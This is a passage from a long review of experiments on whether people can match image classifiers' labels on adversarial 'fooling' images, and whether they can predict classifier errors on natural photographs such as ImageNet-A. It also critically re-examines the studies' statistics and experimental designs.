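Firestone made a similar argument about the blindfolded participants. The draft had warned that a statistic with a chance level of 45% could mislead readers. Firestone accepted that the original paper could have been clearer, but said most readers would have assumed a chance level of 50%. Since 88% is further above 45% than above 50%, the correct baseline makes the result stronger. This is hard to dispute as an argument that agreement exists, but it doesn't answer the other half of the criticism, that the 88% figure doesn't show how many images each person matched.

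Firestone defended counting people by comparing the experiments to a diet trial. To test the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, researchers could measure the dieters' average weight loss or count how many of them lost any weight. If 95% lost weight, the claim is false, even if most lost only a pound. An average loss of 10% of body weight might be less convincing, because a few people could have lost a great deal while most gained a little. Firestone considered both approaches valid and thought it best to use them together.

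The diet analogy works well for the claim it targets, because counting people rules out that a few very perceptive participants produced the whole effect, which mean agreement alone cannot do. But someone deciding whether to go on the diet would want to know how much weight people lost, and someone deciding whether to rely on human guesses about a classifier would want to know how closely those guesses match its answers.

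Firestone's last statistical point was that mean agreement is above chance in all eight experiments, so the original conclusion also holds on the critics' preferred measure. Dujmović and colleagues agreed about the numbers. They withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound", which all three reviewers had objected to, and rewrote the section to explain that the share of people above chance can show whether there is any agreement beyond luck, while mean agreement shows how much there is. They still objected to the stronger wording in the original paper and maintained that above-chance agreement can arise between two systems that work in fundamentally different ways.

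The remaining dispute was partly about what Nguyen and colleagues had claimed. Firestone understood them to say that their fooling images were, as a rule, totally unrecognizable, and quoted a private message in which Nguyen conceded that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". Dujmović and colleagues replied that the published claim was only that it is *possible* to produce such images. On that reading, a few images that people cannot match to their labels are enough to make the claim true, however high the average agreement over the whole set. The data contain such images, though how many depends on the test. When people had two options, they preferred a random label to the machine's for only three of the 48 images, but when they had 48 options, about 21 images did not show agreement above chance.

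### From 91% of people to 91% agreement

In replying to the review, Dujmović and colleagues said that readers could take the sentence about 98% of observers to mean that if 100 people look at an adversarial image, 98 of them will choose the machine's label. Press reports from 2019 show that this worry was justified. The news agency UPI (2019) wrote that more than 90 percent of participants in the two-label experiment "made the same decision as the computer", without mentioning chance. On average, participants agreed with the computer 74% of the time.

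Agreement between people and machines fell from 74% in Experiment 1 to 62% in Experiment 2, where the choice was harder. A reader of the news site European Scientist would conclude that it rose from 75% to 91%, because the site mixed the two measures. It reported that people and computers chose the same answer 75% of the time in Experiment 1, but wrote of Experiment 2 that "91 per cent of the human participants agreed with the machine's first choice".

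## Does the agreement survive harder answer options and other images?

Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether the agreement would hold with other labels and other images. In one of them, people picked the machine's label about half the time when the three other options were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the others were competitive labels, which also fit the picture's colours and shapes. That is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Each experiment had 200 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

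| Experiment | Images | Options | Chance level | Agreement with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 patterned images | Machine's label and 3 random labels | 25% | 49.8% |
| 1 | Same 10 | Machine's label and 3 competitive labels | 25% | 28.5% |
| 2 | The image most like each of the same 10 categories | Machine's label and 3 random labels | 25% | Well above chance |
| 2 | The image least like each category | Machine's label and 3 random labels | 25% | Well below chance |
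| 3 | Patterned and static images made for ImageNet networks | 10 labels | 10% | About 26% |
| 3 | Patterned images made for a digit network | 10 digits | 10% | 13.5% |
| 3 | Static images made for a digit network | 10 digits | 10% | 10.4% |
| 4 | New static images | 3 images, for a given label | 33.3% | At chance |
| 5 | 20 images that fool at least nine of ten networks | Machine's label and 3 random labels | 25% | Well above chance |
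| 5 | Same 20 | Machine's label and 3 competitive labels | 25% | Slightly below chance |

Firestone objected to much of this in a peer review of an earlier draft. That draft had no Experiment 5, and the researchers had picked the images for Experiment 2 by their own judgement.

### An orange curve that a network labelled "volcano"

For Experiment 1, Dujmović and colleagues randomly drew ten patterned images from the 48 that Zhou and Firestone had used, and checked that none simply depicted its label, as the chain-link fence image does. In the earlier 48-label task, people had matched these ten to the machine's label 7.9% of the time, not far below the 10% for the whole set, so they were not unusually hard.

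One of the ten is the fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. That leaves less than 1% for the other 999 labels combined. Even if "lighter" had all of it, "volcano" would still be 99 times as probable. Removing labels would only raise the probability of "volcano", because softmax depends on the gaps between the scores. The network would therefore choose "volcano" whatever other labels an experimenter offered.

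For a person, the other answer options matter. A participant who saw "volcano" beside random labels such as "penguin", "baseball" and "computer keyboard" could choose it just because the image had an orange glow. Half of the participants instead saw it beside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". A lighter has a flame, a missile has a fiery exhaust and a lamp has a lit shade, so the glow no longer singles out "volcano". Someone who recognized a volcano would still choose correctly, but someone going by the glow would be right about one time in four.

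Averaged over the ten images, agreement was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with competitive ones. Corrected for guessing, agreement fell from 33% to 5%. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people use visible features to narrow the labels to a group and then guess within it. The gap between the two-label and 48-label results in the original experiments suggested the same kind of partial knowledge.

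Zhou and Firestone had already tried a harder alternative, the network's second choice, and people still preferred the first choice 62% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues think this was a weak test. When a network gives its first choice a probability above 99%, its second choice gets less than 1%, and people have no particular reason to find that label tempting.

The two groups also disagree about what Zhou and Firestone had claimed. In the review, Firestone said that he and Zhou already held that people make educated guesses from superficial features. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the pair had claimed the opposite. The original text supports this reply, since Zhou and Firestone concluded from the second-choice experiment that people can appreciate "deeper features within adversarial images". The volcano item suggests that for some images the useful feature may be as superficial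 as an orange glow.

### Who chose the rival labels?

Firestone's main objection to Experiment 1 was that it came close to "double-dipping", because the researchers used their own human perception to pick labels that looked like good rivals, and then found that other people were tempted by the same labels. Firestone added that Zhou and Firestone never said people would rank the machine's label first among all 1,000, that their own second-choice experiment had already shown agreement falling with harder labels, and that 28.5% is still significantly above chance.

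Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged the risk of double-dipping but said they had limited it by avoiding competing labels related in meaning to the machine's label. They did not claim that agreement would also be close to chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. They relied instead on the size of the drop, arguing that a few well-chosen competing labels should not have removed most of people's advantage over chance if people could identify a single category in these images, as the network does.

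Firestone questioned even this precaution. For the "baseball" image, the researchers allowed "parallel bars" as a rival label but not "basketball". Firestone suspected that this helped their case, since nobody would mistake one ball for the other by sight. The researchers replied that they had left out related objects to avoid favouring their own hypothesis, and gave the example of "acoustic guitar" as a rival for "electric guitar". Their reply is convincing for the guitars, because a participant who saw a guitar could easily have picked the wrong one, but it is less convincing for the balls.

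Firestone is right that the 28.5% figure means little by itself. It could have been 10% with better alternatives and 40% with worse ones. The result even gives Firestone some support, because if the machine's labels had looked arbitrary, people should have chosen them much less often than three alternatives picked for their visual fit, and they didn't. But it also shows that, for a typical image in this set, the ImageNet list contains several labels that people like about as much as the machine's. Anyone trying to predict the machine's answer has to choose among all of these, since the competing labels usually haven't been removed beforehand.

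### The best and worst images of a category

Agreement in the original experiments varied a lot from one image to the next. One explanation is that the network has learned only some categories in a humanlike way. If so, people should agree with the network on any fooling image for those categories. Dujmović and colleagues tested this in Experiment 2, using the five images that Nguyen and colleagues had made for each category. A separate group of 100 people picked the image most like the category and the one least like it. In the main experiment, 100 people then saw the most-like images for ten categories, and another 100 saw the least-like images. Each image came with the machine's label and three random ones.

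The network was more than 99% confident in both sets, but people responded to them differently. With the most-like images, the average score was about two standard deviations above chance (a standard deviation here measures how much scores vary between participants). With the least-like images, it was about one standard deviation below chance, so people avoided the machine's label. For example, 75% of participants had matched the "tile roof" image to its label in the random-label half of Experiment 1. When the researchers swapped in another image for the same category, about 17% did.

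Dujmović and colleagues took this as evidence that the network does not represent even a subset of categories in a way that closely resembles human recognition. That conclusion is a little too strong. The evolutionary algorithm stops wherever it finds something that raises the score, so a network that responds both to rows of tiles and to some texture that people ignore would yield both kinds of image. The experiment shows that the network's tile roof category includes things that a person's does not, but the two could still partly overlap.

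Firestone objected to how the images were selected. Zhou and Firestone had used all the images that Nguyen and colleagues displayed in their paper, whereas Dujmović and colleagues had looked for images that people could not match. Nobody had denied that such images exist. Zhou and Firestone had written that attacks might always produce a mix of images that people can and cannot match, and Firestone pointed out that the best and worst images together still gave above-chance agreement. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the question was whether the choice of images within a category matters, which it clearly does, rather than whose selection was better.

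In the draft, the researchers had chosen the best and worst images themselves, as they had in Dujmović and colleagues' 2019 conference paper. The reviewers asked for a poll of other people, and the published experiment, which uses one, found the same pattern. Polling removes the suspicion that the researchers' taste produced the result, but it doesn't make the images representative, since the poll asked for the two extremes. The images in Nguyen and colleagues' paper are not a random sample either, because authors may well display their more striking examples. Neither experiment measures how often people would agree with the machine on an image drawn at random from the algorithm's output.

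### Digits, and a "lesser panda"

Nguyen and colleagues had made patterned and static fooling images for two networks, one trained on ImageNet photographs and one on MNIST digits. In Experiment 3, Dujmović and colleagues showed every participant ten images of each of these four types, with ten fixed labels to choose from. After excluding two people who had clicked too fast, they found about 26% agreement for the ImageNet images. For the digit images, agreement was close to the 10% expected by chance, at 13.5% for the patterned ones and 10.4% for the static ones, the only type statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

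Agreement varied widely from image to image, which the averages don't show. In the 2019 conference paper, which covers a similar experiment with ten options, Dujmović and colleagues report that agreement on individual images ranged from 5% to 59% for patterned images, 3% to 53% for static ones and 5% to 36% for digits. Participants said they were less confident about the digit images than about the others, and their confidence was far below the network's 99.6% for every type.

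Firestone noted that agreement on the patterned digits was still above chance, even though the researchers had written that such images looked "completely uninterpretable" to them. Dujmović and colleagues attributed the excess to participants' preference for answering "0" (16.8% of answers) and "1" (14.3%). After they allowed for this preference, 16 of the 20 digit images remained, and average agreement on those was 10.2%.

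This explanation doesn't quite work. With one image per digit, a person who always answers "0" matches the network once in ten, so a preference for "0" cannot raise the overall average above 10%. If the 16 images are those that the network did not label 0 or 1, their baseline is even lower, because about 31% of the answers went to those two digits. The other 69%, spread over eight digits, gives 8.6% each. So people probably did pick up something from the patterned digits, but very little, since an agreement rate of 13.5% is only about one more match for every 28 images than a rate of 10% would give.

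Another reason Firestone discounted the digits is that few people propose digit networks as models of human vision. That is a fair point about theory, but it matters less to whether people can anticipate a machine's answers, since digit networks are machines too.

The machine labeled one of the images in Experiment 3 "lesser panda", and participants were reluctant to choose that label. Firestone suggested that they may not have known what a lesser panda is. The image has a red patch in the middle, and Firestone predicted that people would have chosen the label at above-chance rates if it had been "red panda", ImageNet's other name for the animal.

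Dujmović and colleagues replied that other images with low agreement had familiar labels, including "cheetah", "golden retriever", "stopwatch" and "soccer ball". This is their best point, because one obscure name cannot explain failures on soccer balls. They also argued that everybody knows what a panda is, which should be enough to tell it from a centipede. The objection seems stronger than this reply, since the panda everybody knows is black and white, and a red patch would count against it. Finally, they argued that if the word "red" did raise agreement, it would only show that people match colours. That would still show that the wording of a label can change the result, and ImageNet has many obscure names.

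### New static images

Zhou and Firestone's participants had matched images resembling television static to labels more often than chance, but those images came from the evolutionary algorithm. For Experiment 4, Dujmović and colleagues made their own with a version of the method used for the panda image. They started with random coloured pixels instead of a photograph and applied the method repeatedly until the network's confidence in a target label exceeded 99%. They made one set to fool AlexNet and another to fool ResNet-18, a newer convolutional network.

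Participants saw three of these images at a time, along with five photographs of the target object, and had to say which of the three contained it. Agreement was at chance for both networks, and it was not significantly above chance for any single image. The sample was large enough that the experiment would probably have detected even a small effect. If the new images lack the small object visible in each evolved image, that could explain why people succeeded with the evolved static but not with the new static, though nobody has compared the two side by side.

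Firestone accepted this result, calling Experiment 4 the paper's most interesting contribution and agreeing that it "really does show chance-level classification". But Firestone objected to the draft abstract's claim that it was "easy" to generate images with no agreement, asking why the other experiments had so often failed to do so if it was easy. Dujmović and colleagues answered that the word referred to Experiment 4, the only experiment in the draft for which they had made the images themselves. They replaced the claim with a statement that there are well-known methods of making such images.

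### Images that fool almost every network

The reviewers raised a more basic problem. If two networks also disagree about an adversarial image, then disagreement between a person and a network is not evidence of a deep difference between people and machines. Dujmović and colleagues responded with Experiment 5. From 10,000 images made with Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm, they picked 20 that at least nine of ten convolutional networks labelled the same way, with a median confidence of about 93%, after one of the researchers had removed any that plainly depicted their label.

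There was reason to expect people to do well on such images. Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture predicts that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target when the attack is robust, its noise is visible, the image transfers between systems, and the system under attack matches human accuracy on a wide range of pictures. Nguyen had also written to Firestone that people can decipher robust, transferable adversarial images very well.

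This time, the researchers asked 20 people to suggest three labels for each image and used the suggestions as a guide when choosing competitive labels from the ImageNet list. With random labels, participants again chose the machine's label much more often than chance. With competitive labels, they chose it slightly but significantly less often than chance, unlike in Experiment 1. Using other people's suggestions answers the complaint that the researchers relied on their own impressions. But it still favors the competitive labels, because a label that some people suggested for an image is more likely to appeal to others.

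Dujmović and colleagues then found that two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, and estimated that a network and a person did so about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks. The networks agreed with one another more on these images than on those from Experiment 1, but people's agreement with the networks was no higher.

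The 90% agreement between networks follows largely from how the researchers chose the images. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and if nine networks share a label, 36 of those pairs (80%) agree. The 10% agreement between people and networks is hard to reconcile with the other result from the same participants. Given four labels, they chose the machine's label only slightly less often than the 25% expected by chance. Nearly every network also gave that label, so a random person and a random network should have agreed on roughly a fifth of the images. Both figures are far below 90%, even though the networks had 1,000 labels to choose from instead of four.

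The experiment is an incomplete test of the knowable-noise conjecture. The noise was visible and the images transferred between networks, but the selection did not require the images to keep fooling networks after rotation or resizing, and AlexNet, one of the ten networks, is much less accurate than humans. The conjecture is also vague about what counts as resembling the target. It fits the result with random labels but not the result with competitive labels.

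The ten networks were also all trained on ImageNet. The reviewers had suggested comparing networks trained on different sets of photographs. Dujmović and colleagues did not run that comparison, but they added a passage acknowledging that networks might respond more like people if their training images were closer to what people see. Without that comparison, this difference in images could still explain part of the gap between people and networks.

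### Eyes or concepts?

Suppose a network labels a field of static "robin" and a person sees no robin in it. The person may have a different concept of a robin from the network's, or their eyes may have missed the pattern. Zhou and Firestone favoured the second explanation for very fine alterations like the panda's. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* generalises this argument about visual acuity by distinguishing competence, which is what a creature or machine knows, from performance, which is what it does with that knowledge under practical limits. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, so they evidently expect things to fall even though their clumsiness hides it.

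People looking at adversarial images may be in a similar position. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees what the monitor displays, with sharp vision only at the centre of gaze. Firestone proposes testing whether this matters by giving the machine the same limits and checking whether the difference shrinks.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) did something close to this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave each of ten networks a filter that blurs images as the eye does, more strongly towards the edges, and then altered photographs until the networks mislabelled the blurred versions. A cat photograph that the networks labelled a dog gained features that look doglike to people too, and it swayed the answers of people who saw it for a fraction of a second. Firestone treats this as a case in which a limit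 of the human eye was mistaken for a difference between human and machine minds, but grants that such limits need not explain every failure.

The blur may be only part of the explanation, because the alterations also had to fool many networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues observe that images optimized against more models or viewpoints sometimes look more meaningful to people, whether or not a filter is involved. They also report that people cannot recognize any meaningful structure in the panda's perturbation even when it is magnified enough to be visible. This counts against the acuity argument, since sharper eyesight would apparently not reveal a gibbon.

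Dujmović and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that acuity is the main explanation. First, the same algorithm produced both images people could match and images they could not, as in Experiment 2. It would be odd if the network relied on invisibly fine detail only in the images where people disagree with it. Second, some attacks don't involve fine detail. Changing a picture's colours or turning an object to an unusual angle can make a network fail, and people can easily see these changes. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that networks often rely on features "that humans can see but ignore".

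The argument from a shared algorithm works for the patterned images, and Firestone agrees in the review that acuity does not explain those. The argument does not apply to the static images of Experiment 4, which were made with a different method that adjusts every pixel separately. People found nothing in the static, and Firestone would still explain that result by acuity. The argument from colour and angle shows that people and networks differ in ways unrelated to eyesight, but it does not settle whether such a difference or acuity explains the result for the static images.

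Direct questions can also misestimate how far people and machines overlap, because much of what people know through perception is latent or unavailable for explicit report. Lepori and Firestone make this point in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, a study of hearing. A forced choice between three images requires less of people than a free description, but it is still a direct question.

### Experiments that could separate the two sides

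For the patterned images, the two groups disagree more about which comparison matters than about the data. Both accept that the machine's label beats a random one and often loses to a well-chosen one. It would be fairer to pick images at random from the algorithm's output and labels at random from all 1,000, rather than choosing either by eye, and have people rate how well each label fits. The ratings would show where the machine's label ranks on average among all 1,000. If it typically came in the top few, Zhou and Firestone's stronger wording would have some basis. If it typically came around 200th, people would still prefer it to a random label about four times in five, but their choices would be almost useless for predicting the machine's answer.

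An experimenter could test the acuity argument more directly by repeating Experiment 4 with images that a network must recognize through an eye-like blur. The images should be made in the same way and target only one network, so that only the blur changes. A simpler version would enlarge the original images until single pixels are easy to see. If people began to pick the right image, limited acuity had been preventing them from doing so. If they stayed at chance while the network remained 99% confident, acuity would not explain this result, the only one in this set that it still might.

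## Can people tell when a machine will misclassify an ordinary photograph?

Two groups have tested this with unaltered photographs, and their results seem to conflict. Nartker and colleagues found that people can predict which photographs a machine will misclassify, and how. Folke and colleagues had people choose between the true label and the machine's wrong one, and a typical participant picked the machine's label only about 26% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Weak eyesight is unlikely to explain this failure, because the photographs had no faint pattern hidden in them. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the questions and scoring.

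### Photographs that a network got wrong

Both groups used natural adversarial images. The best-known collection is ImageNet-A, 7,500 images that Hendrycks and colleagues gathered from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They chose its 200 categories so that any confusion between them would be a serious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, which reveals more about a classifier's faults than mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

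The researchers ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of every photograph and discarded the photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the true label more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 photographs of each kind of confusion and picked clear ones by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those.

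Hendrycks and colleagues hand-picked the photographs to avoid blur and clutter, the most obvious signs that a classifier might struggle. This makes the classifier's errors harder for people to predict.

There are still other signs that a network may misclassify a photograph. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described several common errors. Networks sometimes stretch a category too far, labelling a tricycle as a bicycle or a digital clock as a calculator. They also label the surroundings, so that a hummingbird feeder becomes a hummingbird and snow becomes a shovel. A person could plausibly guess these mistakes, but it is harder to see how anyone would guess the labels for the researchers' swimming alligator, which changed erratically from one video frame to the next.

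ResNet-50 scored about 2% on the collection, although ordinary classifiers usually correctly classify at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs in the same 200 categories. Training on perturbed images lowered the score slightly, to 1.7%, and pretraining on about ten times as many photographs raised it to 11%. Of the models tested, a large version of DeiT scored highest, at 28%. DeiT is a vision transformer, a network that relates patches of the image to one another instead of using convolutions.

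Those scores go up only to early 2021 and shouldn't be taken as a description of current models. Newer models that match a picture against written labels correctly classify 91% to 93% of a cleaned-up set of standard ImageNet photographs, according to *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025). Researchers still use ImageNet-A to test robustness, as in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), but a current model may well get many of its photographs right. Studies so far have tested only whether people can predict the mistakes of older networks.

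### Five experiments on anticipating errors

Nartker and colleagues, including Zhou and Firestone, extended the 2019 experiments from manufactured images to ordinary photographs. Their examples include a bird casting a shadow, which a machine might label "sundial", and a straw beach umbrella, which it might label "broom".

In Experiment 1, participants predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. A person could often be right simply by picking the odd-looking pictures, such as one of a straw umbrella, without knowing anything about how a machine would classify them.

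In Experiments 2 to 4, participants had to say how the machine would misclassify each photograph. Oddness alone doesn't help with this, because it gives no reason to prefer "broom" to some other wrong answer. Participants could predict these mistakes too. The first four experiments all used a forced choice between two alternatives. In Experiment 5, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to watching a machine at work, and participants could still anticipate misclassifications.

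Nartker and colleagues say that participants predicted the errors "accurately". That word needs the same caution as the claims of the 2019 paper, where participants could agree with the machine reliably more often than chance and still agree with it at a low rate. Nartker and colleagues explain their results by saying that people without special training have a sense of which photographs are difficult to classify. That would be enough for Experiment 1, which doesn't require knowing what a network will answer. Predicting "broom" requires something more specific, but perhaps only noticing that straw looks like a broom.

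### The true label as a tempting answer

Folke and colleagues asked 160 people to predict the answers of ResNet-50. They chose 30 categories, ranging from ones the network found easy to ones it found hard, and planned three trials for each:

- a standard ImageNet photograph that the network got right
- a standard ImageNet photograph that it got wrong
- an ImageNet-A photograph, which it also got wrong

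They had to drop one of the standard errors, which left 89 trials.

Each trial offered two labels. When the network had misclassified a photograph, the choices were its wrong answer and the true label. For example, the network labeled one standard photograph of an accordion "vacuum" and an ImageNet-A photograph of an accordion "breastplate". When the network had classified a photograph correctly, the choices were the correct label and the category the network most often confused with it. Participants therefore had to decide whether the machine had made a mistake, and a person who saw an accordion had an obvious reason to answer "accordion".

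A quarter of the participants got no help. The others saw saliency maps, example photographs, or both. A saliency map shows which parts of a picture contributed most to the network's answer. The researchers made each map by covering the picture with 1,000 random masks, one at a time, and averaging the masks, weighted by how probable the network's answer remained under each. The examples were four training photographs, two for each label, chosen so that a simplified model of a human learner, given them, would assign the network's answer a probability above 80%.

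Folke and colleagues report the results as coefficients of a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up the effects of each condition and converts the total into a probability. If *s* is the sum of the coefficients that apply to a trial, the probability of a correct prediction is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

When participants have no help, *s* is −1.06 for an ImageNet-A photograph, which gives a probability of 26%. Saliency maps add 1.01, raising *s* to −0.05 and the probability to 49%. For a photograph the network got right, *s* without help is −1.06 + 4.64 = 3.58, or 97%. The table converts the coefficients to probabilities for all the conditions. These figures describe a typical participant and category, because the regression also allows for differences between people and between categories.

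| Help given | Network wrong, ImageNet-A photograph | Network wrong, standard photograph | Network right, standard photograph | Predicted errors that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% | 90% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% | 90% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% | 75% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% | 79% |

The last column is a further calculation that counts any choice other than the true label as a prediction that the machine was wrong. It assumes equal numbers of ImageNet-A photographs and correctly classified ones. By this measure, participants without help rarely predicted an error, but were nearly always right when they did.

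Saliency maps almost doubled the share of ImageNet-A errors that people predicted, from 26% to 49%, and lowered their accuracy on the photographs the network got right by only about three points. Examples raised the share of predicted errors by ten points, but they also raised false alarms from 3% to 12%, so people had partly just become more suspicious of the machine. Folke and colleagues describe the improvement from maps as about four times as large as that from examples, but by their own coefficients it is a little over twice as large.

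Even with maps, participants predicted only about as many errors as a coin toss would. The researchers had also built both kinds of help from the network's actual answer. For example, participants could guess from a map highlighting one shiny panel of an accordion that the answer might be "breastplate". Some of the improvement may therefore come from such hints rather than from a better understanding of how the network would classify the next photograph.

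Folke and colleagues had expected natural adversarial images to be harder to predict than artificial ones, whose distortions people can often see, but they did not test artificial ones. They found that ImageNet-A photographs were no harder to predict than the network's everyday errors (participants were right 26% and 27% of the time, respectively). The difficulty evidently applied to the network's errors in general.

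### Belief projection

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) give the likely reason in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. When people are asked for the machine's answer, they report what they see themselves, which is called belief projection. Psychologists have found that people predict one another in a similar way, using their own preferences and judgements as a first guess at someone else's.

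Their experiment used the same kind of choice with a larger group. After excluding people who answered too fast, they had 631 participants. Each made 150 predictions about a "robot" that classifies photographs, which was a version of ResNet-50 with a modified last layer. The robot classified 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. Participants received no feedback.

Three imaginary participants are useful for comparison. One who guesses at random would be right half the time on every kind of photograph. One who understands the machine perfectly would always be right. One who always recognizes the object and assumes the machine will classify it correctly would score 100% when the machine is right and 0% when it is wrong, or 33% overall with these proportions.

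The 76 real participants who got no help scored 85% when the machine was right and 33% when it was wrong. Their overall score was 50%, the same as guessing would give, but they clearly were not guessing. They behaved mostly like the third imaginary participant.

The clearest evidence that participants project their own answers onto the machine comes from how familiar the categories were. Seven other people had said which pairs of categories they thought they could tell apart. Most people can distinguish a barn from a flagpole, but far fewer can distinguish a Border terrier from a Norwich terrier. If participants are projecting, familiarity should help them when the machine is right and hurt them when it is wrong, and Yang and colleagues found both effects. Someone sure that a picture shows a barn will say that the machine labelled it "barn", and will be wrong when the machine labelled it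 "flagpole". Simple faith in machines would not obviously produce this pattern, since a person can only favour the true label after recognizing the object.

A general warning did not stop participants from overestimating the machine's accuracy. Yang and colleagues told participants at the start that the robot sometimes made mistakes, but they still predicted the true label for two thirds of the errors. The word "sometimes" may have misled them, since two thirds of the answers were wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' participants were also too optimistic about a question-answering network, though by a smaller margin.

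Maps and well-chosen examples together reduced projection. Participants who saw both predicted 44% of the machine's errors instead of 33%, but their accuracy on the photographs it classified correctly fell from 85% to 79%. Their overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, a gain that depends on how often the machine was wrong. If it had been right on two thirds of the photographs, the same rates would have given an overall accuracy of about 68% without the explanations and 67% with them. The explanations made people expect errors more often, but hardly improved their ability to tell which photographs the machine would misclassify.

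The two experiments also gave different results for examples. In Folke and colleagues' experiment, examples helped people predict the machine's errors but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Yang and colleagues found that showing examples had no reliable effect on either, but among the groups that saw examples, carefully chosen ones led to better predictions than random ones when the machine was right. The experiments made different comparisons, and Yang and colleagues used many more pairs of similar categories. In both experiments, people shown saliency maps predicted more errors and did slightly worse on correct answers.

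People can also assume that what is easy or hard for them is easy or hard for a machine. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that when an AI fails a task that humans find easy, people treat the failure as strong evidence about its performance in general, which distorts their expectations. Someone who sees a classifier label an alligator as a cliff may conclude that it performs badly in general, although it gets most standard photographs right.

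### Three differences between the tasks

In the 2019 experiments with perturbed images, Zhou and Firestone left out the true label and told participants that the machine had given a surprising answer for every picture. Participants could not go wrong by projecting their own answer onto the machine, because that answer was not shown. The same person could therefore fail Folke and colleagues' task and pass this one with the same understanding of the machine.

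In Nartker and colleagues' Experiments 2 to 4, as in the 2019 task, the true label was not a sensible answer. Asking participants how a photograph would be misclassified told them that it would be, so they only had to think of what else it resembled. Yang and colleagues' warning gave people much less information because it did not identify which answers were mistakes.

Experiment 1 and Folke and colleagues' task asked different questions. A person who thinks "the machine will probably get both of these right, but the straw umbrella is the riskier one" can correctly answer a question about errors. Asked which label the machine gave to the umbrella, the same person will say "umbrella" and be wrong. A strong expectation that the machine is right therefore leads to a wrong answer about the label but doesn't prevent a correct answer about errors.

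Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Let *H* be the share of the machine's errors that people predicted, and *F* the share of its correct answers that they wrongly took for errors. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A person who cannot tell errors from correct answers has a d′ of zero, however suspicious or trusting they are. Someone who must pick the error from a pair of photographs, one of each kind, should succeed with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

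For Folke and colleagues' unaided participants and ImageNet-A photographs, *H* is 26% and *F* is 3%, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a predicted success rate of 82% with pairs. Yang and colleagues' unaided participants, with 33% and 15%, would get about 66%. Neither group ran this test or published the calculation. It is rough because it assumes bell curves of equal width and the 3% is close to zero. Still, participants who seem very poor at predicting errors had quite a lot of information about them, as one would expect if Nartker and colleagues are right.

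Some of that information may have come from the labels people chose between. When the network had misclassified a photograph, the alternative to the true label, such as "accordion", was the label the network had given that photograph, whereas for a correct answer it was a category that generally resembles the true one. People may have chosen "breastplate" because the picture looked a bit like a breastplate, without considering whether the machine was likely to fail. That would still be projection, but it would give the right answer here.

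The account also holds only if people and machines find some of the same photographs hard, and there is decent evidence that they do. Without help, Yang and colleagues' participants did better on the machine's correct answers in categories where the machine was more accurate. *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* found that pictures people recognize quickly withstand attacks on a classifier better than pictures that take them several seconds to recognize. That result concerns perturbed images, so it supports the account only indirectly.

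The images that people find difficult overlap only partly with those that models misclassify. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu et al., 2025) found consistent differences between the mistakes of people and of models, even when the model was more accurate overall. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that people find clear and ResNet-50 got wrong. Because people find these pictures clear, their sense of difficulty can only reflect the remaining differences between them, such as an unusual material or a strong shadow.

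### When photographs come one at a time

In Experiment 5, people saw photographs one at a time, without being told which ones the machine had misclassified. They could still predict its errors, so they don't seem to need a side-by-side comparison or confirmation that an error occurred. This contradicts part of the explanation based on forced choice.

The difference between asking about errors and asking about labels remains after the check. When photographs appear in a stream, a participant can still respond to an odd shadow without naming "sundial", and the true label is not offered as an alternative answer. Participants may also compare each photograph with earlier ones, which would make the task more like a choice between two pictures than it looks.

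Scoring could explain the rest. Suppose a participant watching the stream flagged 26% of the machine's errors and 3% of its correct answers, the rates from Folke and colleagues' experiment. That person would be able to anticipate misclassifications, flagging errors almost ten times as often as correct answers, but would still miss about three errors out of four. Success in Experiment 5 therefore does not by itself contradict Folke and colleagues' 26%. The two results would conflict only if people watching a stream caught most of the errors while raising few false alarms.

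A cleaner experiment would show the same photographs, one at a time, to two groups. One group would say whether the machine will be right, and the other would choose between the true label and the machine's answer. Both groups would know the proportion of errors. For photographs the machine gets right, the second group would see a wrong label that another network had given, so that the wrong labels were as plausible for these photographs as for the misclassified ones. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, have already asked the first group's question, showing people single labelled images and asking whether a classifier would label each one correctly. If the two groups had a similar d′ but the second predicted far fewer errors, projection would be changing people's answers without reducing their ability to tell errors from correct classifications. If d′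 also fell in the second group, then asking for a label makes people overlook warning signs they would otherwise use.

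## Do perturbations made for machines change what people themselves see?

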